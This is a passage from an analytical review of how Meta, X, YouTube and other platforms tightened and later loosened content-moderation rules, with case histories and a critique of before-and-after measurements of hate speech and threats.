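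In *Scope Creep* (2023), Mchangama, Fanlo and Alkiviadou measured how much platforms' hate-speech rules covered. They work with The Future of Free Speech, a project that wants narrower hate-speech rules, but they based their coding on archived texts that others can check. The table shows how many of the eight platforms covered each kind of content in their hate-speech policies.

| Content covered | 2014 | 2018 | 2023 |
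|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in general | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Incitement to violence or threats | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Dehumanisation | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Slurs | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Harmful stereotypes | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The average number of characteristics the policies protected, such as race or disability, also rose from under five before 2011 to twelve by 2020. So the text of hate-speech rules mostly tightened during the years Marchal and colleagues studied, although this doesn't show that bad press was the reason.

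Individual platforms did not always follow the trend. YouTube banned slurs and malicious stereotypes in 2006, dropped both from its definition in 2008 and brought them back in 2019. Someone who compared only the first and last versions would miss the eleven years when the rule was looser.

*Scope Creep* also has evidence on regulators and rivals. In 2017 Germany passed the Network Enforcement Act, which threatened platforms with large fines over illegal posts. Mchangama and colleagues found that platforms had broadened their rules both before and after 2018, with no uniform jump once the law existed. Imitation looks more likely in their data than in the survival model. Twitter and Reddit were the last of the eight platforms to ban hate speech, and their first policies protected far more characteristics than those of earlier adopters had. They may have copied rules that had become standard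 by then. A model that tests for copying between one policy change and the next would miss this, because those rules had developed over years.

Changes in enforcement did not always follow changes in the written policy. YouTube removed 18,950 videos for hate speech in the last quarter of 2018 and 88,589 in the same quarter of 2019, after it had broadened its policy. Hate speech's share of all removed videos rose from 0.2% to 1.5%. Although the policy had not noticeably narrowed, the share had dropped to 0.7% by the second quarter of 2020, possibly because the pandemic left YouTube with fewer reviewers.

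### Rule changes since 2022

The studies by Marchal and colleagues, Decode Democracy, and Dubois and Reepschlager end before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and *Scope Creep* ends before Meta loosened its rules in January 2025. Later work using the Platform Governance Archive shows that whether rules tighten or loosen now depends heavily on the subject. Adrian Kopps's *Two years after the takeover* (2024), published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, examines Musk's first two years of ownership. Twitter, which Musk renamed X, dropped its rules on misinformation about COVID-19, election results and crises such as wars. It widened its child-safety rules to include physical as well as sexual abuse. On hate and violence, it removed a ban on misgendering transgender people but extended its ban on threats to cover less serious harm.

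X made its penalties milder in several of these areas, limiting the reach of many posts that it would previously have removed. Stray (2026) notes in *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* that the core definitions of forbidden content hardly changed. Yet X suspended 104,565 accounts for hate speech in the first half of 2022 and only 2,326 in the second half of 2024. A researcher who coded only the definitions would therefore miss much of the loosening.

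Even careful readers can disagree about whether a platform's rules became stricter or looser. Kopps describes X's rules on violent speech as broader than Twitter's were before the takeover. Global Voices, an international media network, used the same archive and concluded that X had "significantly softened" the rules in October 2023. Both could be right, because Global Voices looked at a single revision, and a platform can tighten a rule and later undo part of the change. Any study that codes changes as stricter or looser therefore needs to state its starting point.

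Platforms other than X also loosened their rules. Katzenbach, Kuznetsova and Dubois found three phases in the election rules of major platforms, according to ZeMKI's summary, *New publication on election related policies of social media platforms*. Platforms first tried to protect elections from interference, then accepted a wider responsibility for public debate, and in the last few years have scaled back some of those commitments. The researchers link the shifts partly to particular events, especially recent US elections. *The Emergence of Misinformation in Platform Governance* (Katzenbach, Dergacheva and colleagues, 2026) also connects changes in misinformation rules up to 2023 to elections, conflicts and the pandemic.

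The changes that Open Terms Archive recorded in the summer of 2025 also differ by subject. YouTube began to allow claims of fraud in Brazilian elections, and LinkedIn removed hate-speech protections for transgender people, while Meta gave itself the power to disable accounts that like or save child abuse content. A platform may also tighten its rules again after loosening them. *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy* (Sifaoui, 2025) reports that X expanded its civic integrity policy in November 2025 and listed elections, censuses and major referendums among the events it covers.

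Child safety is the only subject on which both X and Meta tightened their rules in this period, probably because almost nobody campaigns for looser ones. Organised groups campaign for and against rules on elections and gender identity, and whichever side gains influence can ask for a revision. If the same holds for AI assistants, their thresholds on politically disputed subjects will be the least stable. Researchers will be able to check this using the Platform Governance Archive, which now also collects the policies of generative AI services.

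## Case histories of platform reversals

Counts of rule changes leave out what pressure a company was under and how it explained its decisions. Histories of individual companies supply some of this information. Meta, Twitter and YouTube all tightened their rules between 2016 and early 2021 and later loosened them. Two smaller companies, OnlyFans and Parler, changed course because of banks and app stores, which can cut off a business without any new law.

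### Meta tightens its rules

After the 2016 US election, journalists and politicians blamed Facebook for spreading false stories and hosting a Russian influence campaign. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025) reports that the company responded by hiring many moderators, building software to detect harmful posts and becoming the world's leading funder of outside fact-checkers. Zuckerberg expected this to earn goodwill, especially among Democrats, but both parties kept attacking the company.

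Facebook also kept revising its hate-speech rules. The change log on Meta's old policy page lists 25 dates between May 2018 and February 2024, eight of them in 2020. That July, more than 1,000 advertisers joined a boycott of Facebook over hate speech. In August the company banned blackface and claims that Jewish people run the world. On 12 October it banned Holocaust denial, two years after Zuckerberg defended leaving it up. Facebook said it made the change because antisemitism was rising and many young people knew little about the Holocaust. Jewish groups had been asking for the ban for years, so the boycott probably influenced the timing.

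Facebook suspended Donald Trump's account after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Its owner, Meta, began relaxing its policies well before the changes it announced in 2025. Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, a University of Pittsburgh timeline, records that in November 2022 Meta quietly began to accept advertisements claiming the 2020 election was stolen. Meta reinstated Trump in January 2023 and lifted the last restrictions on his accounts in July 2024. That August, it ended its practice of temporarily demoting posts while fact-checkers examined them.

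### Meta loosens them in January 2025

In a book published before the 2024 election, Trump wrote that Zuckerberg would "spend the rest of his life in prison" if he did anything illegal this time. Trump won in November, and Zuckerberg visited him at Mar-a-Lago over Thanksgiving. *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's Sprint to Remake Meta for the Trump Era* (Isaac, Frenkel and Conger) reports that Zuckerberg then decided on sweeping changes and worked them out in six weeks with no more than a dozen advisers. Such changes normally took months and involved outsiders. For an earlier revision, Meta had consulted human rights practitioners, social psychologists and religious groups, among others, and published a summary of their disagreements.

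Zuckerberg announced the changes on 7 January 2025. Meta was also facing a federal antitrust trial, and Zuckerberg was expected to be among the first witnesses. When a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats, Trump answered "Probably", according to OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025). Trump had reason to claim credit, so his answer is weak evidence of Zuckerberg's motive.

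Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, the renamed hate-speech policy, has a change log that shows the exact wording added and removed. These are the main differences.

| Subject | Before 7 January 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the policy | Hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may promote offline violence | Deleted |
| Mental illness as an insult | Banned for every protected group | Still banned, except "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation" |
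| Exclusion from jobs | Banned | Still banned, except "gender-based limitations of military, law enforcement, and teaching jobs", and the same for sexual orientation on religious grounds |
| Comparisons with objects | Ban on "women as household objects or property" and on calling transgender people "it" | Deleted |
| Expressions of hate | Ban on "I hate" and "I don't like", and on declaring oneself racist or homophobic | Deleted |
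| Denying that a group exists | Banned | Deleted |
| COVID-19 | Ban on blaming a protected group for the virus | Deleted |
| Slurs, blackface, Holocaust denial | Banned | Banned |

A few edits tightened the rules instead. For example, the ban on political exclusion now also covers calls to imprison people for belonging to a protected group.

Meta's new hate speech wording applies worldwide, but Meta ended fact-checking first in the United States, and its move of moderators to Texas covered only US content review. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) points out that several kinds of newly permitted speech are illegal in most European countries. Meta added a note telling users in the European Union how to request removal on legal grounds. In Europe, the law now sets the threshold for those posts, and Meta applies it only after someone complains.

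Content may still be banned after the ban is deleted from the public text, because moderators work from longer internal rules, as The Independent noted. Schneider wrongly lists comparing Black people to farm equipment as newly permitted; Meta had only moved that ban to another line.

Better evidence comes from Meta's training material for moderators, which The Intercept published in *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) two days after the announcement. The material permitted "Mexican immigrants are trash!" but not a post calling Hispanics dirty. Much of the difference arises because Meta protects immigrants only against the worst attacks, which it calls Tier 1, but also protects ethnic groups against the lesser insults in Tier 2. When Meta moved comparisons with filth from Tier 1 to Tier 2, immigrants lost their protection against them, even though the edit doesn't mention immigrants. After publication,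 Meta told The Intercept that one example marked as permitted, an insult to a transgender teenager, was a mistake.

Meta mainly argued that it had been over-enforcing. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) argued that wrongly removing even 1% of posts would affect millions of people. He said automatic filters would now look only for illegal content and severe violations, and Meta would act on other violations only after a user reported them. Over-enforcement was a real problem. EFF had criticised it for more than a decade. According to a 2020 document EFF cites, algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly flagged Arabic posts 77% of the time.

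Over-enforcement is a reason to change enforcement, but Meta also changed the rules themselves. Letting users call gay people mentally ill doesn't correct any mistakes by the filters. Meta justified this part by saying that its restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". Joel Kaplan, its head of global policy, argued that people should be able to say on Facebook what they can say on television or in Congress. EFF, which had at first welcomed parts of the announcement, replied that Meta was applying this standard selectively and seemed more interested in appeasing the new administration. Inserra (2025), in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, defended the changes as a gain for free expression. A business lecturer quoted by Ortutay (2025), in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*,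 thought Meta wanted to win favour in Washington and save money on moderation.

Isaac and colleagues interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees, executives and advisers, who described two motives for the change. Zuckerberg wanted to position Meta for a Republican government, and he had long complained in private that progressives were policing speech. If they are right, the distinction between learning and yielding is too simple for this case. Zuckerberg may have yielded in the years after 2016 and returned to his own view once the pressure reversed. The text Meta adopted in January 2025 was still in force in late November 2026.

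### Twitter before and after its sale

In May 2020, Twitter widened its civic integrity policy, which covers elections. In November, it labelled posts that claimed victory too early. The policy came to include a strike system that permanently suspended users who broke the rules more than five times. Twitter suspended Trump in January 2021, citing the risk of further incitement to violence.

Twitter began loosening its election rules before Elon Musk bought the company. *Tracking Social Media Platforms’ Fluctuating Approaches to US Elections* (Silva and Schwanke, 2024) records that Twitter stopped removing claims of a stolen 2020 election in January 2022, nine months before the purchase. Twitter told CNN that it had designed the policy for use during an election, and that Joe Biden had by then been president for a year. This is a reasonable argument, but the claims were still circulating,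 and a congressional committee was still investigating the riot they had helped to cause. Fading attention explains the timing better than any new demand on Twitter.

Musk completed the purchase in late October 2022, and his changes came in stages:

- In the first weeks, Twitter dropped its COVID-19 policy and began to demote many hateful posts. It also reinstated most suspended accounts, after Musk had polled his followers on the idea.
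- In April 2023 it deleted the ban on "misgendering or deadnaming of transgender individuals" (deadnaming is using the name a person had before transition).
- Later in 2023 it removed its policy on misinformation in crises. It also dropped its bans on "unverified information about election rigging" and on "claiming victory before election results have been certified".

The archived text that HIIG examined also shows that X tightened some rules. X added guidelines against using "coded language" to incite violence and removed an exemption for violent resistance in armed conflicts. It also promised to reduce the visibility of posts that deliberately use the wrong pronouns for someone, but only "where required by local laws". Musk said that a Brazilian court had forced this change, that X was appealing, and that it should not apply outside Brazil.

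X said it loosened its rules for the sake of free speech, under the slogan "Freedom of Speech, Not Freedom of Reach". Critics point to Musk's politics and his campaign against what he calls the "woke mind virus". The two explanations differ less than they do at Meta, because Musk had announced his views before he bought the company. Nobody had to persuade or threaten the old management into adopting those views, because Musk replaced it when he took over.

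Musk also cut the staff who enforced the rules. Twitter lost 15% of its trust and safety team days before the 2022 midterm elections, and X cut half of its election integrity team in September 2023. Even rules that X didn't change could therefore weaken in practice. Advertisers pushed for stricter rules. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half, but he kept the looser rules. This case contradicts the theory that thresholds follow revenue, probably because Musk had taken the company private and was willing to bear the loss.

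### YouTube drops its election rule

YouTube left claims of widespread fraud online for five weeks after the 2020 election. The Los Angeles Times' *Weeks after election, YouTube cracks down on misinformation* (2020) notes that critics had faulted YouTube for doing less than Twitter and Facebook. On 9 December, YouTube announced in *Supporting the 2020 U.S. election* (2020) that it would remove new videos claiming that widespread fraud or errors had changed the outcome. It justified the change on procedural grounds, saying that the deadline for states to settle disputes over their results had passed the day before and that it already banned such claims about earlier presidential elections.

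On 2 June 2023, YouTube stopped removing false claims that widespread fraud had occurred in past US presidential elections, just under two and a half years after it introduced the rule. YouTube reported in *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* (2023) that it had removed tens of thousands of videos, but now thought the rule might curtail political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence or other real-world harm". It kept its bans on misleading people about when, where and how to vote, and on false claims that could discourage voting.

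YouTube cited experience with the rule and made a narrow change, which suggests learning, but it published no evidence. When a reporter asked how the company had reached its conclusion, a spokesperson referred them to its statement, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). YouTube's account of the rule's origin had also changed. In 2020 it presented the ban as an extension of an existing policy on past elections, but in 2023 it wrote that it had "first instituted" that policy in December 2020. The new account made the ban look like a response to a moment that had passed rather than a routine application of existing policy.

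Outsiders disagreed about the reversal. VOA's *Experts Divided as YouTube Reverses Policy on Election Misinformation* quotes Paul Barrett of New York University, who thought the reversal welcomed people who deny election results. Others told VOA that the rule had led YouTube to remove legitimate videos. YouTube may also have wanted to save money. Pitt Cyber's timeline for the same month includes a Senate letter stating that layoffs had left YouTube with only one global lead on misinformation policy.

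Political pressure on YouTube is easier to document for 2025. *House Republicans subpoena Google and YouTube parent* (Goba, 2025) reports that the House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Republican Jim Jordan, subpoenaed YouTube's parent company Alphabet on 6 March. On 23 September Alphabet's lawyers replied that YouTube would offer creators banned under its old COVID-19 and election rules a way to return. CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* quotes the letter's promise to protect free expression "no matter the political atmosphere". The lawyers also wrote that the Biden administration had "pressed the Company regarding certain user-generated content". Within days YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit that Trump had brought over his suspension.

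Raskin (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, accused Alphabet of making a "coerced confession" to please Trump. He based this on interviews with 20 Alphabet employees, who faced criminal penalties for lying. None of them described coercion by the Biden administration. One executive in charge of content rules did not recall any change to the vaccine policy because of pressure from the administration. Another employee confirmed that YouTube first banned certain claims about COVID-19 vaccines in October 2020, when Trump was president.

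Raskin's evidence is strong against the claim that Biden's officials created the policy, but weaker against the letter itself. Many of the quoted answers were versions of "not that I can recall", and officials can press a company without threatening it. Raskin and Jordan were also both writing as partisans. Still, Alphabet volunteered its account of Democratic pressure while it was under a Republican subpoena and being sued by a Republican president, so its explanation of the old decision may have depended on who was asking.

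### Banks and app stores

OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography, announced on 19 August 2021 that it would ban sexually explicit content from 1 October, while still allowing some nudity. It said it had to comply with requests from its banks and payment providers. Its founder, Tim Stokely, told the *Financial Times* that banks were refusing to process its transfers and closing the accounts of sex workers. The site's creators, who stood to lose their income, protested. On 25 August OnlyFans suspended the ban, saying it had "secured assurances" that it could continue supporting its creators.

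Some observers suspected another cause, Mastercard's upcoming rules requiring stricter checks on the age and consent of people in pornography. Stokely denied that the rules had influenced the decision. In both explanations, the pressure came from the financial industry, and nobody claimed that OnlyFans had changed its view of the content's harm. OnlyFans dropped the planned ban after six days, before it took effect.

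Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, had few rules until January 2021. After the Capitol riot, Apple and Google removed it from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler came back online in February with a new host and new moderation plans. Apple readmitted it in April, but Google did not do so until September 2022. Parler adopted Apple's threshold only on Apple's devices. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2021 that Parler hid posts it had labelled as hate from people using iPhones, while people using the web could click through to read them.

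AI companies depend on the same intermediaries when they sell assistants through app stores and take card payments. They could adopt Parler's solution even more easily, by giving the phone app a stricter system prompt than the website. An auditor who tested only one could miss the difference.

### The order of pressures

Press coverage and public anger were the first to push the three large platforms towards stricter moderation. Advertisers and the Capitol riot added to that pressure in 2020 and 2021. Axios' *Online content policing loses steam* describes the companies as "operating in parallel" through the pandemic, then choosing different courses as their priorities changed.

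Much of the later loosening came before Trump returned to power. Twitter stopped removing stolen-election claims in January 2022, Meta changed its advertising rule that November, and YouTube dropped its ban in June 2023. A Democrat was president throughout, and Trump's re-election was far from certain. Public attention had moved on, and technology companies were cutting costs. Axios notes that moderation teams were an obvious target because they don't directly bring in revenue. This fits the account in which rules weaken once an outcry has faded.

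Republican pressure on the platforms also grew from early 2023, when the party took control of the House and began investigating them. This pressure may have contributed to YouTube's decision, so its effects can't be fully separated from those of fatigue and cost-cutting in these cases. Trump's victory best explains the timing and subject matter of Meta's later changes, which focused on immigration and gender.

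Imitation also played a part. Zuckerberg said Meta would replace fact-checking with notes written by users, "similar to X". Jordan said he hoped other companies would "follow the lead of X and Meta", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Meta copied X more than two years after Musk bought it. By then, Musk had shown that a platform could survive loosening its rules, and he had become an ally of the incoming president. The survival model of Marchal and colleagues could easily miss a delay that long.

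### Speed and duration

Loosening was clearly faster than tightening at Meta, which built up its hate-speech policy over years of revisions and cut it back in a single revision. The other cases don't show the same difference. YouTube put its ban and its repeal into effect on the days it announced them. Musk dropped some of Twitter's rules within weeks but took most of a year to drop others. Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump within two days of the Capitol riot.

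After a shock, platforms seem to decide quickly about particular accounts but take longer to write broad rules. They can repeal a broad rule quickly because they don't have to define anything new or train moderators to recognise it. Some measures last much longer than others.

| Measure | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's fact-checking in the US | December 2016 | Announced January 2025 | About 8 years |
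| Facebook's ban on Holocaust denial | October 2020 | Still in force in November 2026 | Over 6 years |
| YouTube's ban on 2020 fraud claims | December 2020 | June 2023 | Just under 2.5 years |
| Facebook's suspension of Trump | January 2021 | January 2023 | 2 years |
| Twitter's suspension of Trump | January 2021 | November 2022 | 22 months |
| OnlyFans' ban on explicit content | Announced August 2021 | August 2021 | 6 days, never in force |

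### Rules that stayed, and the problem of famous cases

Some rules survived every change in outside pressure. YouTube still bans lies about when and where to vote, X kept its central ban on attacking people for characteristics such as race or religion, and Meta kept its bans on slurs and Holocaust denial. The measures that companies dropped mostly concerned issues that divide the two American parties, such as the 2020 election, the pandemic, immigration and gender identity. A lie about the date of an election can keep either party's supporters from voting, so neither party gains much by defending it. Law may also help preserve some rules. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany and several other countries, so Meta would have to remove much of it there whatever its own policy.

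These cases can't show how often platforms reverse their rules, because they are famous for being reversals. If a platform has 100 rules and reverses five, journalists will write about the five, and someone who learns about the platform from case histories might conclude that its rules rarely last. In July 2023, a month after YouTube's reversal, Wenn found in *How Meta, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube plan to address 2024 election misinformation* that most of the four platforms' policies on election misinformation had not changed since the 2022 midterms, although enforcement was inconsistent. Some reversals may also go unreported. Silva and Schwanke, who built their timeline from announcements and news reports, warn that missing information may mean a platform has quietly withdrawn a policy.

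One partial remedy is to examine a whole document instead of its best-known changes. Before January 2025, Tier 1 of Meta's hate-speech policy, the strictest tier, contained 21 prohibitions, counting each list item separately. Even after Meta's well-known loosening of the policy, 15 of them, about 70%, are still in Tier 1. Meta moved some of the other six in part to Tier 2 and deleted the rest. This percentage counts every rule equally, though, and the six that Meta removed or weakened included some that had protected immigrants and transgender people, the groups at the centre of the political argument.

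## Before-and-after measurements of loosened moderation

Several measurements compare what users saw before and after Meta and X loosened their moderation, and they seem to conflict. Meta reports that hateful content did not become more common on its platforms in 2025, while an outside study found that hateful comments to members of Congress more than quadrupled.

### Meta's own figures

Meta's main measure is prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) explains that the company samples content and labels how much of it "shouldn't be there". A post's chance of entering the sample is proportional to its views (Facebook, 2019). Unlike a count of removals, prevalence includes posts that nobody detected or reported. Facebook (2021) called it "the most important metric".

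In its first report after loosening moderation in January 2025, Meta said the prevalence of most kinds of violation had stayed about the same. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06-0.07% of views to 0.07-0.08%, or about one more view in every 10,000, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Removals changed much more, with Facebook acting on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content that quarter, its lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

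Meta also said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. The company had turned off automated systems that made too many errors, and in some cases it now required several layers of review before a removal. Engadget pointed out that Meta didn't explain how it calculated the 50% figure. If Meta counted mistakes, it could have halved them by removing half as much. For example, if wrong removals fell from 150 out of 1,000 to 75 out of 500, the number of mistakes would halve but the error rate would stay at 15%.

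Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of correct removals worldwide at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's estimate for December 2024 was one to two mistakes in every ten removals, so accuracy may have improved only modestly, though the United States may have done better than the world as a whole.

The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled in eighteen months. This increase is the clearest sign that looser enforcement changed what users saw, since the hate-speech policy that Meta rewrote does not cover such content.

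| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06-0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19-0.20% | Largely new reviewer training, which affected how samples were labelled |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15-0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20-0.21% | "Real world events" |

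Meta published the figures for late 2025 in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and the latest figure in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). It also reported a rise in the second quarter of 2025, which it attributed to "changes we made to reduce mistakes". A company has little reason to blame its own policy unless it believes the explanation, so this is good evidence that looser enforcement exposed users to more violent content. How much of the tripling came from enforcement is unclear, because Meta also changed how its reviewers labelled the samples.

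### Comments to members of Congress

The best-known outside measurement is *Safety Off*, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published on 9 June 2026. CCDH campaigns for stricter moderation. In its petition *Meta must stop enabling violent threats & abuse*, it used the findings to demand that Meta restore its automatic enforcement.

CCDH collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments from the six months before and the six months after Meta's announcement. The comments were on posts by the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most followers, according to WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*. An AI system then flagged comments that probably broke Meta's current policies.

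Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the number of comments also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. The rates in the last two columns are the counts divided by those totals.

| | Before | After | Per 100,000 comments, before | Per 100,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 82 | 136 |
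| Hateful comments | 6,900 | 30,000 | 314 | 536 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 714 | 713 |

Threats and hateful comments each more than quadrupled in number, but their rates per comment rose by about 70%. Harassment grew only in proportion to the total number of comments. The raw count is the better measure of what the politicians faced, since more friendly comments don't make the additional threats less alarming, but the rate better shows whether the typical comment became worse.

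CCDH used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, to flag comments, and put their accuracy at about 79% after checking by hand. This is presumably the share of flagged comments that broke the rules. If the models had been wrong about 21% of all the comments, they would have missed around 1.5 million abusive ones, since they flagged only about 100,000. If 79% is the share of flagged comments that broke the rules, about 6,000 of the 7,600 later threats were real. The fourfold increase would remain after that correction if the error rate was the same in both periods. The British regulator Ofcom warns in *Evaluation in Online Safety* that a classifier's errors can produce a false trend or hide a real one, so it matters whether they are random or systematic.

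Weaker enforcement could explain the increase. The researchers could collect only comments that were still online, so fewer removals would raise the count even if people wrote the same things as before. Ynetnews reports that Meta's automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million between the two periods, while user reports, which Meta now relied on more, rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. Speech that Meta had newly permitted can't explain the increase, because CCDH judged both periods by Meta's current policies and everything it counted was still against the rules in 2026.

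But other things changed at the same time. Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2025, two weeks after Meta's announcement, and his first months in office gave people new reasons to be angry with Congress. Meta also began recommending more political posts, which probably accounts for some of the extra comments. The paper *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* lists the 7 January announcement as a change to both the feed algorithm and policy. CCDH had no comparison platform, so it can't separate the effect of Meta's enforcement changes from the effects of the feed changes or politics.

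In *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*, Christopher reports a later CCDH finding that threats and wishes of harm against ten candidates increased fivefold on X before the November 2026 elections. X had loosened much of its moderation by the end of 2023, so the campaign probably caused much of that rise.

The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, found a nearly fivefold rise in antisemitic harassment on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress. The Jerusalem Post reports that the League analysed 337,763 comments from 1 January to 7 April 2025. Only six days of that period came before Meta's announcement, so the baseline is very short.

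Meta replied to CCDH that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025". According to The Star's *Watchdog*, Meta told the news agency AFP that it couldn't address the claims because it had not received the report before publication. WIRED had sent Meta a list of the abusive comments cited in the report. Meta did not comment on them, but many disappeared from Facebook hours before publication, which suggests that Meta agreed they broke its rules.

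### Flat prevalence and rising abuse

Meta and CCDH can both be right, partly because they measured different things. Meta's figure covers views across a whole platform, and people post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. An extra 23,100 hateful comments on 100 politicians' pages would not visibly change that figure.

The other reason is that Meta changed its definition of hateful conduct between the two measurements. It measured 2024 views under the stricter old rule and 2025 views under the looser new one. In an invented example, 30 of every 100,000 views in 2024 are hateful under the old rule, and 20 of those 30 would also be hateful under the new rule. In 2025, 30 of every 100,000 views are hateful under the new rule. The company would truthfully report that prevalence stayed at 0.03%, but a researcher who applied the new rule to both years would find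 a rise from 20 to 30, or 50%. If views of the newly permitted posts also grew by 50%, hateful views under the old rule would have risen from 30 to 45.

SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Beirut, argued in 2025 that Meta's figures could not be compared with earlier quarters. That is right for hateful conduct, because the definition changed. SMEX also argued that prevalence would look lower because Meta's systems were now searching for fewer violations. This argument is weaker, because Meta estimates prevalence from a separate sample that includes posts its systems missed.

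Loosening the definition of a violation also changes how many removals count as mistakes. Meta estimates precision, the share of removals that were correct, by checking a sample of removed items for violations. Under Meta's rules, removing a post that called gay people mentally ill was correct before January 2025 but a mistake afterwards.

Surveys avoid the problem by asking people what they experienced, regardless of the platform's rules. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California runs a recurring survey, and Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* reports that bad experiences were mostly holding steady. But those data end in January 2025, so they provide a baseline with no later results to compare. In June 2025, campaign groups surveyed about 7,000 Meta users, mainly women and LGBTQ people. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta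 Platforms* presents the results. The same groups were petitioning Meta to restore its protections, and their respondents do not represent users in general.

### Hateful posts written and hateful posts seen on X

In the dispute over X, outsiders mostly count how many hateful posts people write, while Musk's claims are about how many times people see them. Since the takeover, X's policy has been to demote many hateful posts instead of deleting them, so the number of posts could rise while views fall. For example, 100 hateful posts with 300 views each get 30,000 views in total, while 150 posts with 100 views each get 15,000.

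Hateful posts on Twitter rose by about 50% after Musk bought the company, according to a study by Hickey and colleagues that Stray considers the best of those he reviews. The study compared hateful posts with a random sample to allow for changes in overall activity. But the rise began before Musk changed any policy, and the sharp peak in April 2023 probably came from a conservative boycott of Bud Light over its work with a transgender influencer.

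There is less evidence on views, and it comes mostly from X. Musk posted charts showing views of hate speech falling below their earlier level, but gave no definition or method. The analytics firm Sprinklr, using a list of slurs that Twitter supplied, found that toxic posts in January and February 2023 got a third as many views as other posts. X later said that posts it had labelled as hateful got 81% less reach than "healthy" ones. Stray reads these figures as apparent support for Musk's claim that views fell. But both figures compare hateful posts with ordinary posts in the same period, and hateful posts may have had fewer views before the takeover too.

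Outsiders can use likes as an indirect measure of views, and the evidence from likes is unfavorable to X. Hickey and colleagues found that likes on hateful posts rose by 70%. Another study found that likes and reposts per antisemitic post didn't change, though they should have fallen if X was demoting those posts effectively. Stray concludes that only X can determine whether people saw more hate speech, and it hasn't released the data.

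Twitter's old rules may also have protected users less than their wording implied. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from 21 September 2022, about five weeks before Musk took over, using Twitter's own definition of hate speech at the time. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and Twitter had removed violent ones no more often than the rest. Musk owned Twitter for most of those five months, so the result doesn't describe the old management alone. But the paper cites an earlier study in which only 3.6% of hateful English tweets from 2020 were gone after a month.

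If a platform removes 20 of every 100 hateful posts and then stops removing any, the number left online rises from 80 to 100, an increase of 25%. On those figures, weaker removal alone would be unlikely to cause a 50% rise, so people were probably also writing more hateful posts. The reinstated accounts may have contributed. Two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a neighbourhood network, also suggest that moderation mainly affects what people see (*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, 2026).

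### Google's rule for app developers

*Vertical Governance of Online Speech* (McRae, 2025) includes a comparison platform, which the Meta and X studies lack, but it examines a tightening of moderation. It tests whether an app store can change what people encounter on a platform, using Google's 27 July 2022 revision of its policy for apps in the Play Store, the main source of apps for Android phones. The revision, which took effect immediately, restated the ban on threatening and violent content and widened a clause on "sensitive events" such as civil unrest and public health emergencies. McRae found no media coverage of the change.

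McRae compared three similar networks popular with American conservatives. Gettr was already in the Play Store and could be removed. Truth Social, founded by Trump's company, wanted to be admitted. Google had expelled Gab in 2017, and Gab had no plans to return, so the new policy gave it no reason to change. He collected 28 million posts by 62,000 users and scored them with software that rates how threatening a text is.

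His method, called triple differences, compares changes over time, between platforms, and between users who had posted many threats (high-risk) and users who had posted few (low-risk). In an invented example, the average threat score on Gettr falls from 10 to 5 for high-risk users and from 3 to 2 for low-risk users, so it falls 4 points more for high-risk users. On Gab, the score falls from 10 to 9 for high-risk users and stays at 3 for low-risk users, a difference of 1 point. The estimated effect of Google's policy is 4 minus 1, or 3 points. Subtracting Gab's difference removes the influence of political events that affected all three networks alike.

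McRae found that threatening content on Gettr and Truth Social fell sharply relative to Gab. The drop was larger for users whose earlier posts had been more threatening, by 40-60% of the previous average for each standard deviation. It came immediately and lasted until the data ended in December 2024. Users did not appear to censor themselves or move their threats to Gab. Posts about election fraud, vaccines and the Capitol riot also declined, although most of them were legal.

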